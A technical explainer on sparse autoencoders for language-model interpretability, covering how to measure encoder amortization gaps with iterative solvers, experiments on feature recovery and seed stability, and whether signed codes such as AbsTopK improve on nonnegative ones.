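Solving again corrects most of the error in the codes when the dictionary is good, but barely changes their correlation with the true codes when it is poor. The TopK SAE with 12,288 latents still reconstructs slightly better afterwards, so better reconstruction doesn't show that the codes are closer to the true ones.

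*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from SAEs that mostly learned the wrong atoms. With 5,000 true latents, 10 of them active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, only about one of them correct. Replacing the encoder with FISTA hardly helped, but FISTA with the true dictionary recovered the codes almost perfectly. Refitting the values on the SAE's active latents made the codes worse, because most of those latents were wrong.

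For SAEs on real language models, the true dictionary is unknown. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, another iterative solver. This only very slightly reduced the nonlinear part of the SAE's error, which is the part that a linear function of the activation can't predict. Such a small improvement could mean that the encoder's code is already near the best one, that the solver stopped at a poor code, or that the dictionary lacks the atoms it needs.

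### Running the check

To measure the gap in a trained SAE, we freeze D and b and rescale the atoms to length 1, multiplying each latent by its atom's old length. We then choose the penalty, which for TopK is the limit k. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the biases and thresholds imply the penalty weights, after correcting for centring and step size as before. If these weights differ from the ones in the training loss, we run the check with both sets to test whether the encoder solves the problem its activation implies and whether it solves the one it was trained on.

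Estimate L by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by DᵀD and rescales it, and set μ just below 1/L. Each solver step first computes v = z + μDᵀ(x − b − Dz) and then applies the proximal operator:

| Penalty | Next code |
|---|---|
| l1 with weight λ | max(v − μλ, 0) |
| l0 with weight λ | entries of v above √(2μλ), with the rest set to zero |
| At most k nonzero entries | the k largest positive entries of v, with the rest set to zero |

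For a JumpReLU latent with a leftover bias, subtract μ times its l1 weight before applying the l0 threshold.

The l1 problem is convex, so the solver converges to the same lowest objective from any starting code. It has finished when every active atom's correlation with the residual is λ and no inactive atom's is higher. FISTA converges faster. After t steps from zero, the standard bound on how far its objective is above the minimum is 2L‖z*‖²/(t + 1)², where z* is a best code. With L = 16 and a best code of length 1, the bound is 0.033 after 30 steps and 0.0008 after 200. For an input of length 1, the zero code's objective is 0.5, so 30 steps may not be enough to measure a small gap.

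Under an l0 penalty or a limit of k active latents, the solver can stop at a poor local minimum, so it helps to run it from both zero and the encoder's code and keep the result with the lower objective. The plain solver never raises the objective at this step size, so the run from the encoder's code can't end with a higher objective than it started with. Any improvement over the encoder's objective is a lower bound on the true gap between that objective and the global minimum. It also helps to refit the values of the active latents by nonnegative least squares once the set of active latents stops changing.

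Three comparisons between the encoder's code and the solver's are then useful:

- **Objective.** The difference in squared error plus penalty is the amortization gap in the units of the problem. For TopK with k = 2 in the two-atom example, it is 0.18.
- **Reconstruction error.** This shows how much of the gap comes from reconstruction and how much from the penalty. A solver can lower the objective while raising the error, if it uses fewer latents.
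- **Active latents.** Dividing the number active in both codes by the number active in either gives 0.5 for the same example, because the encoder activates both latents and the solver only one.

Comparing the active latents matters even when both errors are zero, because several codes can reconstruct the same activation. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that neither exact reconstruction nor a correct dictionary guarantees the right codes.

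It also helps to optimize the values of the encoder's active latents, under the same penalty, before comparing with the full solution. If this removes most of the gap between the encoder's solution and the full one, the encoder activated reasonable latents but gave them poor values. If only the full solution removes the gap, the encoder activated the wrong latents.

The inputs should include unusual combinations of latents as well as typical ones. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, encoders did worse on combinations withheld from training, and solving again gave modest gains, which were largest on those combinations. Their solver's λ had been 1,000 times the weight used to train the SAEs, so they repeated the test with λ from 0.001 to 2. The conclusion didn't change, but a mismatch that large could easily be mistaken for an amortization gap.

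Checking a sample takes little compute. On an H100 GPU, Choi and colleagues measured 8.2 microseconds per token for 30 FISTA steps and 5 refitting steps with 12,288 latents, compared with 0.14 microseconds for a ReLU encoder. At 8.2 microseconds per token, 100,000 tokens take less than a second. With several hundred steps per token, the whole sample still takes a few seconds.

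## Checking which features the trained autoencoder found

An encoder can find the best codes for its dictionary even when the dictionary lacks some of the concepts in the data. Nobody knows which concepts a dictionary for a real language model should contain, so most of the evidence comes from synthetic data with known features and from comparing dictionaries trained from different random seeds.

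### Clusters that no half-plane can isolate

Hindupur and colleagues generated six round clusters of points in the plane, each representing one concept. The centres are 60° apart around the origin, and their distances from it alternate between 1 and 3. They trained SAEs with 128 latents and used the F1 score to measure how well each latent's activity picked out one cluster. F1 is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the latent's active inputs that belong to the cluster and the fraction of the cluster's inputs that activate the latent.

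The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. This is mostly because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a straight line. The outer clusters form a triangle with the inner clusters inside it, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. A latent that points at an inner cluster also covers both of its outer neighbours. Only a third of the inputs that activate it belong to the inner cluster, which gives an F1 of 0.5. Tilting the line would exclude one neighbour and raise the F1 to 0.67, but no half-plane does much better.

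The region where a TopK latent is active depends on angle, and angle separates all six clusters. In practice, TopK performed about the same on both kinds of cluster and not very well on either, although its best latent captured an outer cluster quite cleanly. The smallest k in the sweep was 4, which may have hurt TopK's performance, since each cluster lies so close to a single ray that one atom per cluster and k = 1 would explain over 99% of the variance.

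All the SAEs ended with similar reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors would not have revealed the merged clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU failed in the same way, although one had an l1 loss and the other an l0 loss. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the shape of the encoder's regions but little about the penalty.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested their own design, SpaDE. Each latent responds to the distance between the input and a learned point, and the codes always sum to 1. Its best latents reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. SpaDE changes both the pre-activation and the activation function, so this result doesn't show which change helped.

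### Concepts that need different numbers of latents

The second experiment trained SAEs with 512 latents on five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had the same total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents, k, on every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on the clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20% on nearly all of them.

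The limit on k doesn't fully explain TopK's result. Suppose a dictionary has atoms in both directions along each of 126 axes. For a Gaussian cluster with equal variance along every axis, the 40 largest coordinates hold about 80% of the variance, yet k = 64 was not enough in the experiment. The clusters' different centres or the difficulty of training may explain the rest.

At the denser settings, some ReLU and JumpReLU latents responded to several clusters. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because each larger cluster includes all the dimensions of the smaller ones.

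The language test used a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%. ReLU and JumpReLU detected different parts of speech best at different levels of sparsity. The vision test used DINOv2 activations for images from ten classes. The F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied between classes, and in all three designs many latents were active together across classes. These SAEs had only 200 latents for activations with 768 entries, so a shortage of latents could partly explain these results.

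Each input in these experiments belongs to one concept, which Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A language model's activation combines many concepts, and separating them is a different problem.

### Too few or too many active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* studies features that do occur together, and in most of its experiments varies only the number of active latents. Its smallest example has five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features.

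With an average of 1.8 active latents, training moved away from the correct dictionary even when it started there. The other four latents each gained a component along the first feature, and this component was negative when the correlation was −0.4. A latent for French poetry could similarly gain a negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together. Uncorrelated features didn't mix at 1.8, but a stricter limit can mix even independent features, as in the earlier example with k = 1.

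Mixing happens because it lowers the error. On the larger dataset with 11 features per input, an SAE limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73 with mixed atoms, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would discard the true dictionary. The same problem affects comparisons between activation functions, because the function with the lower error may have mixed features more effectively.

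The values of k used earlier in training also matter. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when k started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents were wrong when k started at 2 and rose to 11. In the second case, training failed to reach the correct dictionary even though the penalty allowed it.

The best sparsity also depends on width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the latents were cleanest when about 7.6 were active per input, which is how many of the 25 most common features an input contains on average.

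JumpReLU SAEs with a tanh penalty partly avoid the problem of choosing k. Their average number of active latents stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. ReLU SAEs with an l1 loss stay near the true number more consistently in toy models. As before, the likely reason is a gap in the pre-activations around the cutoff.

In toy data, the number at which active latents plateau is a useful estimate of the true number. Features in a real model probably come in all sizes, so there may be no plateau.

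For language models, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. In the toy data, this similarity was lowest at the true sparsity. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers that used only a few latents also did best when the autoencoder had near 200 active latents. The similarity curve can be almost flat over a wide range, so it is better for detecting that too few latents are active than for finding the best number.

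On another Gemma layer, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly when few latents were active, but JumpReLU was much better for classification when many were. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that a separate threshold for each latent helps, because a single setting can activate some latents too often and others too rarely.

### Agreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by atoms gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

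The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an l1 loss shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. The overlap fell with more latents or a larger k and rose with longer training, so a fair comparison has to control for all three.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report numbers for such a comparison in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. All their SAEs in the table have 16,384 latents and use activations from the same layer of GPT-2. A latent is stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain an atom whose cosine similarity to the latent's own atom is 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% do.

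| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with l1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with l1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

At about 60 active latents, ReLU is the most stable and has the worst reconstruction. The poorer fit doesn't fully explain its stability, because ReLU with 91 active latents explains nearly the same variance as TopK with 32 and has more stable latents, 76% against 62%. This agrees with the theoretical comparison, in which many exact fits that tie under TopK have different l1 penalties.

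The difference between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is harder to attribute to the activation function, because a converted BatchTopK SAE is itself a JumpReLU SAE. At similar sparsity, it still has almost three times as many unstable latents as an SAE trained with JumpReLU, so how training sets the thresholds seems to matter.

Stable features can still be wrong; for example, an l1 penalty could merge the same hierarchical pair in every run. Lowering k from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable features from 50% to 62%, but a k that is too small forces atoms to mix features. If 32 is too small for GPT-2, the runs may be learning the same mixtures.

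Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation, which they tested on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the atoms for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane, but their atoms pointed in different directions within it from run to run.

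Longer training doesn't remove the disagreement. In the GPT-2 experiments, 9.8% of TopK latents were unstable after one billion tokens and about 8% after 10 billion. Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the training method in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, all with JumpReLU. One method added an l1 loss and another added a TopK selection step. The l1 method's latents were more consistent across three seeds than the TopK method's. The comparison covers at most the top 0.3% of latents, ranked by how strongly or selectively they respond, so it may not hold for the rest.

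Their own method, which adjusts each latent's bias to keep its activation frequency close to a target, was also more consistent than TopK, with about the same reconstruction error. Greater consistency therefore doesn't require an l1 penalty or the worse reconstruction that comes with it.

### How much of the l1 error is shrinkage?

The trade-off against reconstruction predates the current SAEs. In *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023) learned dictionaries for patches of 137 natural photographs. At equal sparsity, l1 needed ten times as many atoms as CEL0, the continuous version of l0, to reconstruct the patches equally well. They computed the codes with an iterative solver, so a poor encoder can't explain the difference. However, the codes could be negative. The l1 reconstructions also used the shrunken values, so the result reflects shrinkage as well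 as any difference in the atoms.

Refitting the values of the active latents, while keeping the same latents active, separates reconstruction error caused by shrinkage from error caused by the learned features or the choice of which ones are active. When Gao and colleagues did this, shrinkage accounted for only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK.

The GPT-2 numbers show how large the shrinkage would have to be to explain everything. Suppose the ReLU SAE with 62 active latents produced the same reconstructions as TopK with k = 64, but scaled towards the mean by a constant factor. Its unexplained variance would then be

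0.108 + 0.892(1 − factor)²

Setting this equal to the measured 0.167 gives a factor of 0.74. If refitting raises the reconstructions by much less than a third, shrinkage can't be the main reason for the gap.

### What a recovery guarantee requires

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the data determines its features and a simplified version of their algorithm finds them. The first result assumes that each activation is an exact nonnegative combination of a few features, that a feature is not usually weak when present, and that features are nearly orthogonal. It also assumes that, with n features, each occurs on well under 1/√n of the inputs where any other feature occurs. Any two factorizations that satisfy these conditions agree approximately, up to the order and length of the atoms, except that one may split a feature into several.

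The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. A feature that occurs independently on 2% of all inputs also occurs on about 2% of every other feature's inputs, so it violates the condition. In a synthetic test with 256 features, the share of features that the algorithm recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

The training result further assumes that the features point in random Gaussian directions and are about equally common. It also assumes that the encoder weights equal the atoms, the activation function is a smooth approximation of ReLU, every latent has the same fixed negative bias, and the latents learn independently of one another. If there are enough latents and the bias lies in a suitable range, then with high probability every feature gets a latent whose cosine similarity to it approaches 1.

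The theorem requires roughly n(1/p)ˢ latents if each input contains s equally strong features and each latent is active on a fraction p of inputs. For s = 3 and p = 0.1%, that is a billion latents per feature. Chen and colleagues' experiments needed no more than about three per feature, because their latents did interact. Once one latent has learned a feature, the remaining error no longer contains it, so training does little to push other latents toward the same feature.

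The theorem doesn't show that training with an l1 loss, an l0 loss or TopK finds the features, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the three penalties. Its loss contains only reconstruction error. With an exact ReLU, the fixed bias would be an l1 penalty, but only in the encoder.

### What each study holds fixed

Most of these studies change the activation function together with the training loss, so they compare complete methods.

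| Study | What varies | What stays fixed | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindupur and colleagues | activation function and loss | data and width | region shape, penalty and exact sparsity |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, main toy runs | number of active latents | data, width and activation function | little, but l1 is not among the methods |
| Paulo and Belrose, GPT-2 runs | seed, activation function and loss | data and approximate sparsity | activation function and loss |
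| Gerasimov and colleagues | seed, activation function and loss | data order, width and approximate sparsity | activation function and loss |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen runs | seed and training method | data, width and JumpReLU | l1 loss against TopK selection |
| Rentzeperis and colleagues | penalty and number of atoms | data, sparsity and type of solver | shrinkage and quality of the atoms |

### Running a controlled test

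A test with planted features can separate these effects. Its data come from known directions with known nonnegative values, and include cases likely to be difficult: a correlated pair, a feature that occurs only with another, a weak feature, and several features in one plane. Some features should also occur alone, or the data may not determine them.

Train every SAE on the same data, with the same width and number of training steps. Five combinations are enough to separate the activation function from the loss:

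- ReLU with an l1 loss
- JumpReLU with an l1 loss
- JumpReLU with an l0 loss
- TopK with reconstruction error only
- TopK with an added l1 loss

The first two should give nearly the same result, because an l1 loss turns JumpReLU into a shifted ReLU. If they don't, the first thing to check is how the thresholds were trained. k and the penalty weights should be set so that all five methods have the same average number of active latents on new data. The comparison should then be repeated with that average set below, at and above the true number, since a method may look better only because one sparsity level suits it.

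Each combination needs several seeds. With five runs, a latent from one run that has a 50% chance of reappearing in each other run will appear in all four about 6% of the time, so detecting small differences in stability takes more runs. Seeds should change the order of the data as well as the initialization. Paulo and Belrose kept the order fixed in their main comparison, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a shared order probably makes latents easier to match.

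The next step is to match the learned atoms to the planted directions and compare the trained SAE's loss with that of the planted dictionary, using a solver to find the planted dictionary's codes. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, the objective is lower for the wrong features, so better optimization won't help. This happened in *Sparse but Wrong* with 5 active latents. If the planted dictionary has the lower loss, another training run can start from it. If that run ends with a lower loss than the runs from random starts, those runs stopped at a worse solution. If it ends no lower, the encoder probably can't produce the codes that the planted dictionary needs.

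The table lists the likely cause of each symptom and a way to confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct atoms, but active values too low | l1 shrinkage | refit the values of the active latents |
| Atoms contain parts of correlated features, with the same sign as the correlation | too few active latents | raise k or lower the penalty weight, starting from a new initialization |
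| TopK atoms are mixtures that differ between seeds, with nearly equal losses | k too large, so several dictionaries tie | lower k or add a small l1 loss |
| A general latent is off when a more specific one is on, in every run | the penalty favours merged atoms | add inputs where the specific feature occurs alone |
| Atoms differ between seeds but span the same plane | the data doesn't determine directions in the plane | compare the planes instead of single atoms |
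| Common features have atoms that include parts of rarer ones, and the rarer ones have no atoms | too few latents in the dictionary | increase the width and retune the sparsity |
| Correct atoms, but the wrong latents are active | the encoder | solve for the codes with the dictionary frozen |
| ReLU and JumpReLU both merge a weak concept with stronger neighbours | no half-space isolates the concept | test a linear classifier on the planted labels |
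| Only TopK has high errors on concepts with many dimensions | the same k for every input | compare with BatchTopK at the same average sparsity |

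## Deciding whether to drop the nonnegativity constraint

So far, we have paired the l1 penalty, the l0 penalty and the limit of k nonzero entries with an indicator that forbids negative codes. The proximal derivation doesn't require this indicator. Dorrell describes it as common but not essential, and says it reflects the idea that a component should contribute in one direction only. Dropping it changes all three activation functions and the kind of factorization we get.

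### The signed activation functions

One argument covers all three penalties. Without the indicator, each penalty depends only on the absolute values of the code's entries. Suppose we have fixed those absolute values and only have to choose the signs. The penalty is the same for every choice, and the distance to u is smallest when each entry has the same sign as the matching entry of u. What remains is to find the best absolute values, which is the nonnegative problem again with |u| in place of u. So each signed operator takes absolute values, applies the nonnegative operator and puts the signs back:

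- **l1:** sign(u_i)·max(|u_i| − λ, 0), or two-sided soft thresholding
- **l0:** u_i if |u_i| is above √(2λ), and otherwise 0, or two-sided hard thresholding
- **At most k nonzero entries:** AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs

The table applies them to the earlier vector u = (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.8).

| Penalty | Nonnegative code | Signed code |
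|---|---|---|
| l1, weight 0.7 | (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1.3, 0.5, 0, −0.1) |
| l0, weight 0.245 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.2, 0, −0.8) |
| k = 2 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| k = 3 | (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0) | (2.0, 1.2, 0, −0.8) |

Under l1 and l0, dropping the constraint activates the fourth latent and changes nothing else. With k = 3, the fourth latent replaces the third, because −0.8 is larger in absolute value than 0.5.

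AbsTopK differs from TopK without its ReLU, which is not the proximal operator of any penalty. For the earlier input (−3, −1) and k = 1, AbsTopK keeps the −3 because it has the larger absolute value, while TopK without its ReLU keeps the −1.

Dropping the constraint also changes what the encoder bias does. A negative bias is an l1 penalty when codes are nonnegative, but when they are signed it raises the penalty on positive values and lowers it on negative ones. This shifts the range of inputs that give zero without widening it. For example, with λ = 0.7 and a bias of −0.3, two-sided soft thresholding gives zero for correlations between −0.4 and 1.0. A signed counterpart of the usual ReLU SAE therefore needs an explicit λ in its activation function, because with λ = 0 the function returns its input unchanged and the code isn't sparse.

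### From cones to subspaces

With signed codes, a set of active latents can reconstruct any point in the subspace their atoms span, not just points in the cone. The activation (3, −0.5) is outside the toy dictionary's cone, but the signed code (3, −0.5, 0) reconstructs it exactly.

A signed SAE with n latents is equivalent to a nonnegative SAE with 2n latents in exactly opposite pairs. A value of −3 on a signed latent becomes 3 on the opposite latent, and the l1 and l0 penalties stay the same. Likewise, AbsTopK applied to u selects the same entries as TopK applied to u and −u together. A signed code is therefore no sparser than its paired nonnegative version. It uses half as many latents, but it forces every atom to have an opposite.

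Without the nonnegativity constraint, the sign of each latent is also ambiguous. Flipping the signs of an atom, its encoder weights, its bias and its latent changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. This is why Nelson and colleagues define agreement between two SAEs up to order and sign. A meaning found at positive values of a latent in one run may be found at negative values in the next.

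The earlier feature hierarchy example has a less harmless ambiguity. Suppose the inputs are e₁, e₁ + e₂ and, occasionally, e₂ alone. Nonnegative codes rule out the dictionary of e₁ and the merged atom (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Signed codes allow it, with −1 on e₁ and 1.41 on the merged atom for the input e₂. With signed codes, the two-atom dictionary that fits exactly with the lowest l0 penalty has atoms along the two most common inputs, so the merged atom replaces e₂ if e₂ alone is the rarest. Under l1, the merged atom gives a lower penalty than e₂ once e₁ + e₂ is more than 2.4 times as common as e₂ alone. Nonnegativity can therefore help to determine the dictionary when sparsity would favour the wrong one.

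### Concepts that run in two directions

Zhu and colleagues argue for signed codes because many concepts have two opposite directions, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A nonnegative SAE has to use two latents for such a concept or lose one of its directions. They show an AbsTopK latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

Trained nonnegative SAEs contain opposed pairs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) multiplies each latent's encoder and decoder cosine similarities with every other latent and takes the highest product as its score. In JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma, most latents that are active on over 30% of inputs score above 0.9. Two near-duplicates would score just as high, so identifying an opposed pair also requires checking that both cosines are negative.

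An opposed pair can also come from the position of the decoder bias b, even when the concept doesn't have two directions. Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often along one direction. If b sits at 0, one latent is enough, and the average l1 penalty is 2. If b sits at 2, the SAE needs one latent for values above 2 and an opposed one for values below, but the average penalty falls to 1.2. Under a weak l1 penalty, the best position for b is the median. A quantity that is zero on more than half of the inputs has a median of zero, so it needs only one latent. Dorrell explains dense opposed pairs this way and reports that they vanish under AbsTopK. TopK has no l1 penalty, but it similarly favors placing b in the middle, because leaving out the latent then causes less error.

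### AbsTopK on benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. The next table gives the three methods' scores on three tests of the representation. Each cell lists AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU in that order, and higher is better. The absorption score is higher when fewer specific latents fire in place of a general one. RAVEL measures whether latents separate the attributes of an entity, such as a city's country and its language. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier using only a few latents can detect a concept.

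| Model and layer | Absorption | RAVEL | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 0.73, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.73, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.71, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 14 | 0.70, 0.68, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.67, 0.69 |
| Pythia-70M, 3 | 0.54, 0.47, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.60, 0.61 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 | 0.53, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.61 | 0.57, 0.61, 0.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.57, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.52 |
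| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.49 | 0.59, 0.55, 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.78 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 | 0.83, 0.82, 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.78 | 0.85, 0.76, 0.81 | 0.81, 0.84, 0.83 |

AbsTopK leads in 18 of the 24 comparisons, ties in one and trails TopK or JumpReLU in five. Fourteen of the 18 leads are small, at 0.02 or less over the better of the other two methods. The table has no error bars, so some of these leads could be noise.

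The set-up also limits what we can conclude about sign. The SAEs used a k of about a tenth of the model's width: 51 for Pythia, 76 for GPT-2, 230 for Gemma and 256 for Qwen. These are high compared with the 32 or 64 that many studies use, though *Sparse but Wrong* found its best classification results on Gemma near 200. For JumpReLU, Zhu and colleagues varied the sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand, whereas an l0 loss would fit a threshold to each latent, so the comparison may understate what JumpReLU can do. They also didn't include a TopK SAE with twice as many latents, which could have shown whether AbsTopK benefits from sign itself or just from having more directions.

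Nelson and colleagues trained AbsTopK and TopK with the same recipe and k = 40, and found AbsTopK more stable but worse at reconstructing real activations. On Pythia-160M, sparse probing accuracy was almost equal, at 0.906 for AbsTopK and 0.909 for TopK. TopK did better at removing spurious correlations from a classifier, scoring 0.381 against 0.330. Zhu and colleagues, however, found AbsTopK ahead on that test in all eight layers, so its advantage seems to depend a lot on the training recipe.

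### What the negative side ends up holding

The test for spurious correlations sets latents to zero, and Nelson and colleagues suggest that this may favour TopK because zero in its code clearly means a concept is absent. With signed codes, zero lies between two active states. If one of them is "male" and the other "female", setting the latent to zero removes both. Even in a nonnegative SAE, zero means absence only if b represents the state without the concept. In the example with b at the median, a zero on both latents means the quantity has its typical value.

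Many features also have no obvious opposite, for example those for Hebrew script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative side of a signed latent for such a feature either goes unused or represents something unrelated.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calculates the error when two features share a latent. If the features have size 1, are equally common and never occur together, the best single atom points along the difference between their directions. The average squared error is then (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine between the directions and is zero or negative. The error is zero for exact opposites and 0.5 for features at right angles.

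That average error of 0.5 is the same as the best a nonnegative SAE can do with only one latent left for the two features, which is to represent one and ignore the other. So if c is even slightly negative, a signed SAE that is short of latents reduces its error by putting both features on one atom, whether or not they are related. In a large dictionary, many unrelated features will have slightly negative cosines.

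### The sign-aware gated SAE

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives the gate of a Gated SAE two thresholds. A latent is positive if its gate pre-activation is above the upper threshold, negative if it is below the lower one, and zero in between. The paper recommends the simplest version, with one threshold and one scale for both signs. Without biases, this version is two-sided hard thresholding, the signed JumpReLU that Zhu and colleagues left for later work. A gate bias makes the positive and negative cutoffs differ in magnitude, which amounts to a separate l0 weight for each sign.

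In a synthetic test with 128 directions, each used with both signs, 128 signed latents reconstructed the data as well as a Gated SAE with 256 latents. A Gated SAE with 128 latents had about 30% more squared error.

The paper compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs of the same width and of twice the width on real activations. The table shows the difference in the share of variance explained, at an average of 64 active latents. A positive number means the signed SAE explained more.

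| Model and site | Against Gated, same width | Against Gated, twice the width |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0001 | +0.0005 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.013 | +0.022 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.002 | −0.001 |

Comparing SAEs of the same width gives better evidence about the effect of allowing negative activations. At equal width, the signed SAE does moderately better than the Gated SAE on MLP outputs, slightly worse on attention outputs and practically the same on the residual stream. The paper emphasizes that the signed SAE nearly matches or beats a Gated SAE with twice as many latents, but doubling the width hardly helped the Gated SAE, and most of its latents were dead on the MLP outputs (74% on Pythia-1B).

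Signed codes don't guarantee good reconstruction either. With 32,768 latents each, AbsTopK explained 67% of the variance in Pythia's MLP output, the nonnegative Gated SAE 71% and the sign-aware SAE 74%. AbsTopK may have done worse partly because it has to activate the same number of latents on every input, while the other two don't.

The paper also tested whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. Two language models judged 150 latents that were active with both signs, without knowing which method each came from. They agreed on 135, of which only two had clearly opposed sides. One of these contrasted concrete plural nouns with abstract ones. The judges called the two sides unrelated in 64% of the latents, compared with 65% of random pairings of sides from different latents. The rate was similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for opposed pairs from nonnegative Gated SAEs (63%).

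The two judges agreed only moderately, and only 36% of the latents had two sides that both judges could at least partly interpret. But they recognized all four clear opposites that the researchers had planted as a check. Zhu and colleagues' example of "man" and "woman" is therefore probably not typical of signed latents, at least in SAEs like these.

### Deciding on given data

A good first step is to match each latent in a trained nonnegative SAE with the one whose encoder weights and atom are both closest to its exact opposite, and to count the inputs on which both latents are active. If the atoms are exact opposites and the count is zero, one signed latent can replace the pair without losing anything. If the two are often active together, one signed latent could still give the same reconstruction, but it would keep only the difference between their values and lose the fact that both concepts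 were present. This is a reason to keep nonnegative codes.

If two latents have exactly opposite encoder weights and each needs a positive correlation to switch on, they can never be active together, whatever they respond to. A co-activation count of zero is therefore not evidence that they have opposite meanings. To find out whether they do, we have to read the texts that activate each latent, preferably with the pair mixed in among random pairs, as in the audit. For dense pairs, we should also check whether b lies in the middle of a quantity that has only one direction.

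The benefit of signed codes also depends on the number of pairs. If 10% of the latents belong to replaceable pairs, signed codes save 5% of the latents, and the other 90% get a negative side that may come to represent something unrelated. By the paper's estimate, a sign-aware SAE on activations with 2,048 entries saves parameters even if only 0.3% of features come in opposed pairs, but that estimate leaves out the harm done when unrelated features share a latent.

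A second test compares AbsTopK with n latents to TopK with 2n, using the same k. Every AbsTopK SAE can be written as a TopK SAE with twice as many latents, so the best TopK SAE can't have a higher error. If TopK's error is clearly lower, forcing atoms into opposed pairs increases the error, and nonnegative codes fit the data better. If the errors are about equal, signed codes reconstruct the data about as well with half the latents. If TopK's error is higher, its training has failed, and the first thing to check is the number of dead latents.

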